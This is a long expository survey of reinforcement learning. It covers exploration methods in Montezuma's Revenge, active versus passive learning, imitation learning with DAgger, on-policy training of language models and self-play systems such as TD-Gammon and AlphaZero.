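The best-known practical test of exploration is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player searches a series of rooms for keys and treasure. To get the first key, the player must climb down a ladder, use a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. This takes about 70 decisions, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026). *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018)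 reports that uniformly random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps.

An average human player scores 4,753 points in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports a score of 2,497 for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the paper's experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play. The game randomly repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one (a setting called "sticky actions"), so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence.

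One way to improve on this is to give the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, such as 1/√n on the nth visit. But most screens in a complex game appear only once, so simple counts help little. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced the pseudo-count. A model estimates the probability ρ of the current screen, trains on that screen once, and estimates the probability again as ρ′. The pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). A rise from 1% to 2% gives a pseudo-count of about 1, as if the agent had seen the screen once before, while a rise from 1% to only 1.01% gives about 99.

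With this bonus, the agent explored 15 rooms and reached a best score of 6,600. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) used a neural network to estimate the probabilities, and Salimans and Chen list its score as 3,706.

Random network distillation (RND) measures novelty without estimating probabilities. A network with fixed random parameters turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The prediction error is larger for screens unlike those the second network has trained on, so it can serve as the bonus. Burda and colleagues' agents averaged 8,152 points this way, and the best one often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. With about eight times as many frames (16 billion instead of about 2 billion), the average rose by about 24%, to 10,070.

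The level has six locked doors and four keys, each of which works only once. To finish, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors, which means leaving two easy doors shut even though opening them would bring an immediate reward. The bonus was too small to make up for the lost reward, so the agent rarely stumbled on this solution.

### The noisy television

Curiosity is the usual name for a bonus that depends on surprise. In its simplest form, the agent predicts what it will see next and gets a reward for being wrong. Its predictions improve with experience, so the reward for familiar places fades and the agent moves on.

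Rewarding an agent for encountering what it can't predict fails when part of the environment is random. An agent that finds a television showing static can never predict the next picture, so it keeps getting the reward and has no reason to leave. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) still lists this noisy-TV problem as a well-known difficulty.

Burda and colleagues saw the same thing happen without a television in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their agent with a prediction bonus kept walking back and forth between two rooms because, with sticky actions, it could not predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway. It scored 400 points, about a sixth of the score of the agent without any bonus.

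RND avoids this trap because its second network predicts a fixed function of the current screen, not what will happen next. The agent can learn what both rooms look like, and the bonus at the doorway then disappears. Static is harder because every picture of it is new, and Mhammedi and Cohan warn that RND can assign high novelty to random observations indefinitely.

A more direct solution is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead of error. If the error for a new room falls from 0.9 to 0.5 with practice, the agent gets a reward of 0.4, but it gets nothing for static if the error stays at 0.9. RHO-LOSS avoids mislabelled photographs in much the same way. Burda and colleagues objected that such measures take too much computation to use on a large scale. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), an agent rewarded for learning progress made headway in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million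 steps, compared with 50 million for RND. This suggests that resistance to noise needn't slow exploration, though the result comes from only one game.

### Starting from saved states

Salimans and Chen replaced most of the exploration with one human recording. They played the game for about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind their mistakes, and scored 71,500. The agent started training from a point just before the end of the recording. Each time at least 20% of its attempts matched the recorded score, they moved the starting point back a little, until the agent could play the whole game.

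On a version of the combination lock with N steps, this reduces the training time from about 2^N to about N². In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the recording solved the exploration problem, and the agent scored 74,500 after 50 billion frames. But its skill wasn't robust to sticky actions, which it had not met in training. With them, its average score fell to 10,000, close to RND's, although it had played 25 times as many frames.

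Go-Explore gets its demonstrations without a human player. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that agents with bonuses explore badly because they forget how to get back to promising places, and because the random actions they take to explore often kill them on the way. If 5% of an agent's decisions are fatal, for example, it survives the 70 decisions to the first key in less than 3% of attempts.

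Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar screens together. It picks one, restores the game to that exact state, explores from there with random actions, and adds any new situations to the archive. Afterwards, a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method turns the best sequences into a policy that can cope with sticky actions. The resulting policy scored 43,791 points.

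When Ecoffet and colleagues had the search group situations by features they knew to matter (the level, the room, the player's position and the keys), the score rose about fortyfold to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

Mhammedi and Cohan's Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU) achieved the best result of 2026 without such knowledge. It runs many copies of the game in parallel and takes random actions in each for a few steps. When a copy loses a life, GowU replaces it with a duplicate of the highest-scoring surviving copy. If several are tied, it picks the one with the highest RND novelty. Rewards are rare, so scores are often tied, and the search fails without this tiebreaker.

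GowU's searches averaged 98,249 points after 400 million frames each, and the policies trained on their results averaged 196,312 with sticky actions. Each policy used the results of ten searches, which took 4 billion frames in all. Training the policies took far more frames than the searches, so exploration no longer accounted for most of the frames used.

| Method | Extra help | Score |
|---|---|---|
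| Bonus for prediction error | None | 400 |
| No bonus | None | 2,497 |
| Random network distillation | None | 8,152 |
| One human recording | Saved states and the recording | 74,500 (10,000 with sticky actions) |
| Go-Explore | Saved states | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | Saved states, room, position and keys | 1,731,645 |
| GowU | Saved states | 196,312 |

All the highest scores depend on restoring saved states, which removes the main difficulty of the lock. A simulator can restore a state at any time, but a physical robot can't return to the moment before it dropped a cup. Simulated robots do benefit. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a simulated arm the task of putting an object on one of four shelves, with a reward only for success. Go-Explore quickly found solutions for every shelf. A count-based agent found none in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore.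 Mhammedi and Cohan's search took about 27,000 frames on average to first drive in a nail with a simulated hand, though it got an extra reward for touching the hammer.

### Learning skills that help with exploration

Lintunen and Machado tested an agent, Wayfarer, that has to play each game from the start. As it plays, it learns which parts of the game are hard to get to from one another and practises skills for moving between them. It can then choose a whole skill, such as going right and down the ladder, in a single decision. Earlier systems usually learned such skills from an existing dataset. Lintunen and Machado point out that this assumes the dataset already has coverage that only good exploration could have produced.

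The skills worked in unfamiliar places. After seeing only the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, Wayfarer had skills that used ropes and avoided skulls in rooms it had never visited. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, one skill led to a gun that otherwise takes about 600 correct decisions to reach. The agent had learned that skill after 6% of its 200 million frames. Over ten difficult games, the skills raised its median score by a factor of 2.5 at the halfway point of training.

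Wayfarer did better in *Montezuma's Revenge* than the three other agents in the comparison, but its median score over the ten games was only 69% of the human level. None of the four agents got a positive score in *Pitfall!*, where GowU's policies averaged 101,972. GowU had saved states, a signal for each lost life and many times more frames, so we can't attribute the gap to any one of these.

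## Learning from one's own actions and from another's

An agent that explores usually gets different data than a passive learner does, so the data alone may explain its advantage. A stricter test is to give two learners the same data and let only one of them act. Psychologists ran this kind of test on kittens decades before anyone ran it on neural networks.

### The kitten carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked freely while a mechanism carried the other through the same movements, so both saw much the same things. The kittens then faced a "visual cliff" with a shallow edge and an apparent drop. Only the kittens that had walked showed that they could tell the two apart. Held and Hein concluded that kittens need to move themselves to develop visual skills.

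Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, describe a follow-up that rules out differences between animals as the explanation. Each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. It passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. Walk and colleagues suspected that the passengers had paid less attention. They let some kittens watch toy cars race around a track and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Neither group walked, but both could later tell the shallow edge from the drop. Kittens that had spent as long in the light with less to hold their attention could not. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, object that all these kittens could move their heads and eyes, so they were not entirely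 passive. They also mention that the passengers in 1963 may have seen the cliff but not learned which leg movements to make in response.

If so, the two kittens had different data. Both received the same images, but only the walker also had the motor commands that produced them. The passenger was like someone reading the gardener's results without knowing that she had set the dose. The carousel experiment therefore can't show whether an onlooker with a complete record would still learn less than the walker.

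Experiments with people gave mixed results. Held's participants wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They adapted if they walked around, but not if they sat in a wheelchair, whether an experimenter pushed it or they controlled it themselves, so deciding where to go was evidently not enough. Other laboratories found no significant difference between active and passive movement. In a later experiment, 35 pairs of people held sensors attached to the same bar and judged which of two objects was wider. Only one person in each pair moved the bar. Froese and Ortiz-Garin, who ran the experiment, found no evidence that controlling the movement matters in itself, although several participants said they had used strategies that didn't rely on spatial perception.

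### Two networks with the same data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of the carousel in which the passenger gets the complete record of the active learner's experience. They used a standard agent, Double DQN, whose network estimates the value of each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. It keeps its last million steps in a replay buffer and trains on batches from it.

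Ostrovski and colleagues paired two such networks, identical in design but with different random starting parameters. Only one of them, the active network, played during training. Both learned from the same batches of its play, including the actions taken and the rewards received, in the same order and with the same update rule. Training on each of 57 Atari games lasted 200 iterations of a million steps. After every iteration, each network was tested by playing alone for 500,000 steps.

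The passive network generally failed to learn to play well, even though the active network did so from the same data. The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active network usually took, but their estimates for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, they gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of the states in the active network's data. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew as training continued.

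Suppose that in some state jumping is worth 10 and running is worth 6, and that the passive network wrongly values running at 11. Running a few times would correct the mistake. But the active network values jumping more highly and almost never runs, so the batches contain hardly any evidence about running. The passive network therefore still overvalues running when it is tested, and so it runs.

### Why the passive network fails

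One possible cause of the passive network's failure is bootstrapping, in which a network calculates its training targets partly from its own estimates. The target for an action is r + γQ, where r is the reward, Q is the estimated value of the best action in the next state and γ is the discount factor. An overestimate in one state can therefore spread to the states that lead to it. Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network the active network's targets instead. It stopped overestimating relative to the active network, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games they tested. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but is not its main cause.

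In a second experiment, they trained one agent as usual and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on those games. The copy started with a good policy and data from that same policy, yet its play soon deteriorated in all but the easiest games. The same thing happened when the copy learned only to predict the total reward that had followed each recorded action, which is supervised learning without bootstrapping. Its predictions for the recorded actions became more accurate, but its play collapsed because its estimates for rare actions were wrong.

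Changes to the data affected the gap as this explanation suggests. The gap narrowed when the active network took more random actions. Sticky actions, which only repeat the previous action, made no substantial difference. A larger replay buffer for the passive network helped somewhat, but mostly delayed the failure. Training that network more on the same data made it perform worse. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi had earlier got strong results from offline training with all 200 million steps of an agent's history, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the size of that dataset explains the difference.

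The third factor is the network itself. All its estimates depend on the same parameters, so learning about jumping can change its estimate for running, which couldn't happen in a table with a separate entry for every state and action. When the passive network shared the first four of its five layers with the active one and trained only the last, it performed as well as the active one. Training the passive network to copy the active network's estimates for every action also removed much of the gap, and in some games all of it. Those estimates contain information about rare actions that the record of play lacks.

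Finally, Ostrovski and colleagues let both networks play and mixed some of the second network's own games into its training data. When those games made up 10% to 20% of the data, the gap between the networks shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. So most of a learner's training data can come from another agent, as long as the learner can test some of its own estimates.

These experiments used a standard algorithm without the pessimism described in the previous section, and Ostrovski and colleagues limit their conclusion to training without strong safeguards of this kind. A passive learner could also copy the active agent's actions without estimating values, as in behaviour cloning.

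### How copying errors accumulate

A cloned policy may predict the demonstrator's actions well in the states the demonstrator visited, but one mistake can take it to a state the demonstrator never visited, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose a policy trained to imitate a demonstrator runs for T steps, and at each step has a chance ε of making a mistake in states the demonstrator visits. If it loses one point for each mistake and recovers at once, it loses Tε points on average. If it never recovers, it also loses a point at every step after the first mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an earlier result that the loss is at most T²ε. The table gives the results for ε = 0.001.

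| Steps T | Recovers at once: Tε | Never recovers | Bound: T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Over 100 steps, the policy has about a 10% chance of making any mistake. If it never recovers, that mistake ruins about half of the episode on average, so the expected loss is almost 50 times that of a policy that recovers at once.

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which shows the learner how to recover from its own mistakes:

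1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
2. The learner performs the task itself.
3. The expert gives the correct action for every state the learner visited.
4. The learner adds these examples to its dataset, trains on everything collected so far and goes back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the loss is at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is the error on states the learner itself visited. With u = 1, ε = 0.001 and T = 100, uTε is 0.1. But if a single mistake can ruin the whole episode, as when a car drives off a cliff, u can be as high as T, which brings uTε back up to 10. ε may also be higher for DAgger than for cloning, because the learner has to predict the right action in more varied states. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout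 training.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A person supplied the correct steering for each of about 1,000 images per lap. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all alike and rarely showed how to get back to the middle of the track. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15.

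In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so its demonstrations never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's policy travelled about 3,000 of roughly 4,250 units per stage. The best variant of DAgger let the expert take some of the actions in the early rounds. Without this, much of the data showed Mario stuck in the same place.

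### A better bound for behaviour cloning

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that cloning is less fragile than the T²ε bound suggests. That bound takes ε as given, whereas they ask how many demonstrations a learner needs. Suppose each step is worth at most one point, and let |Π| be the number of policies the learner considers and n the number of demonstrations. The old analysis bounded the loss at the order of T² log|Π|/n, and theirs lowers this to T log|Π|/n. When episodes become twice as long, a learner then needs twice as many demonstrations to keep the loss the same, instead of four times as many.

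The learner minimises log(1/p), where p is the probability it gives to the expert's action. Language models train with the same loss, and it was already common in behaviour cloning, so the improvement comes mainly from a new proof about an existing method. The proof counts episodes containing a mistake instead of individual mistakes. Until the first mistake, the learner and the expert go through the same states, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode is the same whichever of them is acting. If that chance is 1%, the learner loses on average at most 1% of the available reward, even if it never recovers from a mistake.

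The old analysis combined two worst cases that can't occur together. If a policy makes mistakes in many episodes, a few demonstrations are enough to detect that it is bad, and if it makes them in only a few episodes, the others are unaffected.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method of correcting the learner during training can improve on their bound for every class of policies, even when single mistakes are cheap (u = 1). Their result has three main conditions:

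- The learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same state.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do.

Ross and colleagues' games probably violate the first condition. In the kart game, the learner imitated a person with a simple linear formula. In Mario, the expert could read the game's internal state, while the learner saw only features of the screen. This may be why correction helped so much in these games. If the expert's choices are partly random, the second condition fails and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², but correcting the learner during training doesn't help in general in that case either.

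Foster and colleagues tested cloned policies on a simulated walker and an Atari game, giving the learner the same network design as the expert so that the first condition held. The cloned policy's loss, as a share of the expert's reward, did not grow significantly with episode length. The loss did grow in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complex policy.

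They also describe an artificial case in which deliberate exploration beats both cloning and DAgger. The learner has to find out which of two experts it is imitating. One state reveals the answer, but neither expert ever goes there, so cloning gets no data from it, and DAgger doesn't direct the learner to it. A learner that goes there on purpose finds out within a few episodes. So acting for oneself and choosing what to find out can bring separate benefits.

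### Language models trained on their own answers

A language model writing text is in a similar position to the kart, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. In 2010, Ross and colleagues tested a simple version of this with a program that read handwritten words one letter at a time and used its guess for each letter to help identify the next. The program identified 83.6% of letters correctly when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. The gain may have been modest because only a small part of the input depended on the earlier guess.

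Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning for language models. A pretrained model learns to predict answers that people or other models wrote. These answers are off-policy data because the model in training didn't produce them. Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, because the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. On-policy distillation combines elements of both and works much like DAgger. A student model writes an answer, a teacher model gives its probabilities for the next word at each step, and the student trains to match them.

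Preference training can be online, with answers that the current model has just written, or offline, with pairs of answers from a fixed collection.

*RL's Razor* (2025) compares how much four training methods make a model forget when it is trained on science questions. Two of them, GRPO and a simplified version of the Reinforce algorithm, train on the model's own answers. The other two, supervised fine-tuning and an offline preference method called SimPO, train on fixed data. GRPO and SimPO also learn from bad answers, while the others learn only from good ones. At the same score on the new task, the two methods that used the model's own answers preserved more of its earlier abilities, so learning from bad answers does not explain the difference. The comparison does not measure how fast each method learns the new task.

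In both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's. The study measures this distance by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. Suppose a model already answers a question correctly 30% of the time, in various wordings. If training only removes the wrong answers, the divergence, averaged over the new model's answers, is ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2. If training instead makes the model always use one correct wording that it previously produced once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9, although the resulting model is no more accurate.

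*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses this effect in a small mathematical model that produces a single word. Even if every demonstration is correct, the learner picks up the demonstrator's style, and this can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem if the model starts with no preference between equally correct wordings and the updates are exact. A finite sample of prompts causes small deviations. The analysis doesn't cover non-linear models or longer answers.

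*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with several tasks, model families and sizes. Reinforcement learning performed well on the new task with substantially less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The main reason was the on-policy data rather than other features of the algorithm, such as an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. The results suggest that slightly outdated data, with answers sampled once at the start of each pass through the data, could also limit forgetting with less compute. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit by training for a while on a fixed batch of the model's own answers.

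*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the idea to models that learn tasks one after another. Earlier on-policy methods often used a copy of the model as a teacher, which adds computation and can make the model drift towards the teacher's style. The new method instead mixes some of the model's own outputs into the ordinary training data. In the hardest test, with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, plain fine-tuning scored −13.93 on a measure of how later training affects earlier tasks, where 0 means no forgetting. On-policy replay brought this to −0.65 with a replay budget of 10%, and to −2.29 with 1%.

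But much of that improvement doesn't require the model's own answers. At the 1% budget, on-policy replay cut forgetting by 46% compared with ordinary replay, which repeats old training examples. Ordinary replay must therefore have scored about −4.2, more than four-fifths of the way from −13.93 to −2.29.

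## Self-play in games: AlphaZero and the conditions it needed

In self-play, a learner plays against copies or versions of itself, so it needs neither a demonstrator nor a record of anyone else's games. Its data changes as it improves, because its opponent improves with it. Self-play has been most successful in board games, where it has produced programs stronger than any person.

### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) compared Tesauro's two backgammon programs. Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself.

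TD-Gammon's network estimates how a game will end from any position. After each roll of the dice, it scores every legal move and plays the best one, for both sides. Training then moves each estimate towards the next one. If the network gives White a 60% chance of winning at one turn and 70% at the next, training raises the first estimate slightly, and the estimates for earlier turns by smaller amounts. At the end of the game, training uses the actual result instead of a next estimate.

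The network started with random parameters, and its early games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in games between people. It still learned elementary tactics within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, although its only input was the number of checkers at each location, while Neurogammon also had features that Tesauro had designed by hand. When he gave TD-Gammon the same features, it played far better than Neurogammon, which is good evidence that self-play was better training than the expert games.

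The encyclopedia article *TD Gammon* reports that a later version trained on about 1.5 million games. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, nearly all experts had used a risky move called slotting for certain opening rolls. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, and slotting virtually disappeared from tournaments.

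Tesauro thought the dice partly explained this success, because they take the players to many different positions. In a game without dice, two copies of a program might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. He expected programs for such games to need some other source of randomness.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Go has no dice. The first program to beat a top professional, AlphaGo, learned from both human games and self-play, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe. A version known as AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. The following year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human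 games. It learns by repeating these steps:

1. A neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability p for each possible move, and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).
2. A tree search looks ahead from that position 1,600 times, using p to decide which moves to examine and v to judge where they lead. It produces a second set of move probabilities, π, which are usually much better than p.
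3. The program picks its move according to π and does the same for the other side until the game ends.
4. The result z is +1 for every position in which the eventual winner was to move, and −1 for the others.
5. Training adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π, and v closer to z.
6. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far, it takes over the production of training games.

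At each step of a look-ahead, the search follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions already examined beyond that move, and U is proportional to p/(1 + N), where N is the number of times the search has tried the move. U is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high probability, p, but the search has rarely tried, like the exploration bonuses that optimistic agents use. When the search ends, π depends on how often it chose each move.

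Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. The search finds that A loses a group of stones a few moves later, so it tries A only 400 times and B 1,200 times. If the program sets π in proportion to these counts, A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.75. The loss that training reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²,

where the last term discourages large parameters θ. With the old probabilities, the middle term is 1.26. If the network learns to give A 0.25 and B 0.75, it falls to 0.56. In similar positions, the network will then suggest B straight away, and the search can use its 1,600 look-aheads to examine what happens after B.

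So the network learns from a stronger player, which is the same network using search to choose its moves. In tests with five seconds per move, the fully trained AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

The program adds randomness to its training games in two ways. For the first 30 moves of a game, it samples its moves from π instead of always playing the best one. It also mixes 25% random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that any move has some chance of being tried.

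### Why an equal opponent helps

A player learns little from games with predictable results. A beginner loses to a champion whatever she does, so she can't learn from the losses which of her moves were good. The result of a game between equals carries one bit of information, while a result that an onlooker could predict with 99% confidence carries about 0.08 bits on average.

In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner because it is a copy of the learner. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had to arrange suitable opponents themselves when they trained a new network against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. A network with random parameters almost always loses to KataGo, so they started with an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time the new network won often enough.

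The active learners in earlier sections chose examples by estimating which would teach them most, but the learner here doesn't choose its opponents that way. Choosing starting positions more deliberately can help, though. Ordinary AlphaZero training starts every game from the beginning, and a game of Go often takes more than 250 moves. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes an earlier method, Go-Exploit, that starts some games from saved positions instead. Go-Exploit learned from fewer games than AlphaZero and played better, in Connect Four and in Go on a small board.

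### The same network trained on human games

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and, after 72 hours, beat it by 100 games to 0. That match is weak evidence for self-play, because AlphaGo Lee had also used some self-play and had an older type of network. Silver and colleagues measured how much the network mattered by training four designs on the same fixed set of 2 million self-play games. Two design changes each raised the Elo rating by about 600 points. A player with a 1,200-point lead wins about 99.9% of games, so the better network might have been enough for a 100–0 result.

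DeepMind's researchers made a fairer comparison by training a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict moves in human games from an online Go server. This network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, or about 1.6 million games of self-play at a steady rate. For a developer who had only a few hours for training, the passive learner would have been the better choice.

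The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves. On a set of professional games, its first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time. AlphaGo Zero's network, which had never seen a human game, matched it 49.0% of the time after three days. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network also predicted the winners of professional games better, but the error they list for AlphaGo Zero is lower, at 0.177 compared with 0.207.

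So a network can get better at predicting human moves without becoming the better player. A perfect imitator of professionals, for instance, would also make their mistakes. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from AlphaGo Zero generating its own games, because the two networks differed in their training targets as well as in the positions they learned from. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of a search, while the other network learned from the single move that a person had played.

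A second instance of AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network, trained for 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same design and learning algorithm, but it started by training on human games and had hand-designed features. Either could have held Master back, but the result shows that a program can play this well without them.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later played new variants more often. Self-play gave the program a chance to learn about ladders, the zigzag chases that Gwern used as an example of what a network can't learn from expert games, but it was surprisingly slow to do so. Human beginners learn about ladders early on.

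### AlphaZero and the number of games

AlphaZero is a more general version of the same method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied it to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with almost identical settings. AlphaZero allows for draws and no longer tests each new network before using it. After four hours of training, it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program that combines search with rules designed by people.

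It's hard to say how many games a strong human player plays in a lifetime, but ten a day for fifty years would be about 180,000. The last column of the table uses this figure.

| Program and game | Games of self-play | Training time | Result of a 100-game match | Human lifetimes of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 27 |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 159 |
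| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish | 241 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo | 132 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero (short run) | 115 |

TD-Gammon's 200,000 games would be about one lifetime. Measured by games, AlphaZero learned far more slowly than people do. The comparison is a little unfair because people start with advice from teachers and books, which draw on millions of earlier games, while AlphaZero had to learn everything from its own games. But the table also leaves out the look-aheads within each game. At 1,600 per move, a 200-move game of Go takes 320,000 of them.

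AlphaZero learned very fast in elapsed time because it generated games on 5,000 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) at once. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on a single chip. The 34 hours for Go come to 170,000 chip-hours, and *Regret-Guided Search Control* cites roughly 1.5 million for the version of AlphaZero published in 2018. Better engineering can considerably reduce the computation needed. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's improvements made it several orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier programs of this type.

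AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, so what it learned in one game didn't help it in another. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

### Rules, simulators and winners

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its developers gave it perfect knowledge of the rules. Its search needed the rules to work out what would happen after moves it considered but didn't play. MuZero, a later program, searched using a model of the game that it had learned itself, but it still needed the real game to practise in.

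Tesauro mentions financial trading as a case where this condition might fail. A trading program may have only a fixed amount of historical data, which can't show how prices would have reacted to a different order. The program could practise in a simulated market, but it would then learn to exploit the simulation's errors.

Even with exact rules, practice has to be fast. If each of AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games had taken an hour on a physical board, one board would have needed about 560 years to host them all. Using many boards would shorten the wait but not reduce the total hours of play. A robot learning to grip cups faces the same problem, because each attempt takes physical time.

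Self-play also needs games that end and a winner that a program can identify. Backgammon games always end, even between random players, because the checkers move only forward unless an opponent hits them. In other games, random players could play forever and never get a result to learn from. The developers therefore ended Go games after 722 moves and counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws. Under the Go rules that people use, the score isn't well defined if a game stops before both players have settled their borders, so AlphaGo Zero trained with scoring rules that a computer can always apply.

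No rule decides which of two essays is better in the way that a game's rules decide who won, so language models that practise on each other's problems need some substitute.

### When beating the latest version isn't progress

In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock loses to always playing paper, which loses to always playing scissors, which loses to always playing rock. A learner that trains only against its latest version can cycle through these strategies indefinitely, beating its predecessor every time but returning to where it began after three rounds. If it trains against all its earlier versions together, it has no reason to prefer any of the three moves, which is correct because none is better than the others.

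This can happen in more complicated games too, such as the video game StarCraft II, in which two players build armies without seeing most of what the other is doing. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, then trained in a league of opponents that included earlier versions of itself and versions trained to find its weaknesses. StarCraft has exact rules, a simulator, a clear winner and two players with opposed interests, but AlphaStar's developers still didn't rely on the simple form of self-play. The human games spared the program much of the exploration, as the recorded game did in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Wang and colleagues suggest that leagues of this kind may leave fewer weaknesses than ordinary self-play, but they take more compute.

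But self-play has worked without human data in some games with hidden information or fast action. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) lists poker and Dota 2, a video game for two teams, among the successes of self-play.

### Partners instead of opponents

All these successes are in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games have a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In a fair game, a player that follows this strategy will at least break even on average against anyone, including people who play quite differently from the copies of itself it trained with.

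The same isn't true when players have to cooperate. Suppose two copies of a driving program practise passing each other on a narrow road, and both learn to keep left, so they never crash. If one of them meets a human driver who keeps right, they crash every time. More practice together wouldn't help, because neither copy ever meets a driver who keeps right, and if only one copy switched sides, it would crash into the other.

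Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory but can hardly succeed without allies. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* reports that simple forms of self-play without human data do poorly with human players. The same goes for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. In games where players can also talk, programs that had learned only from each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

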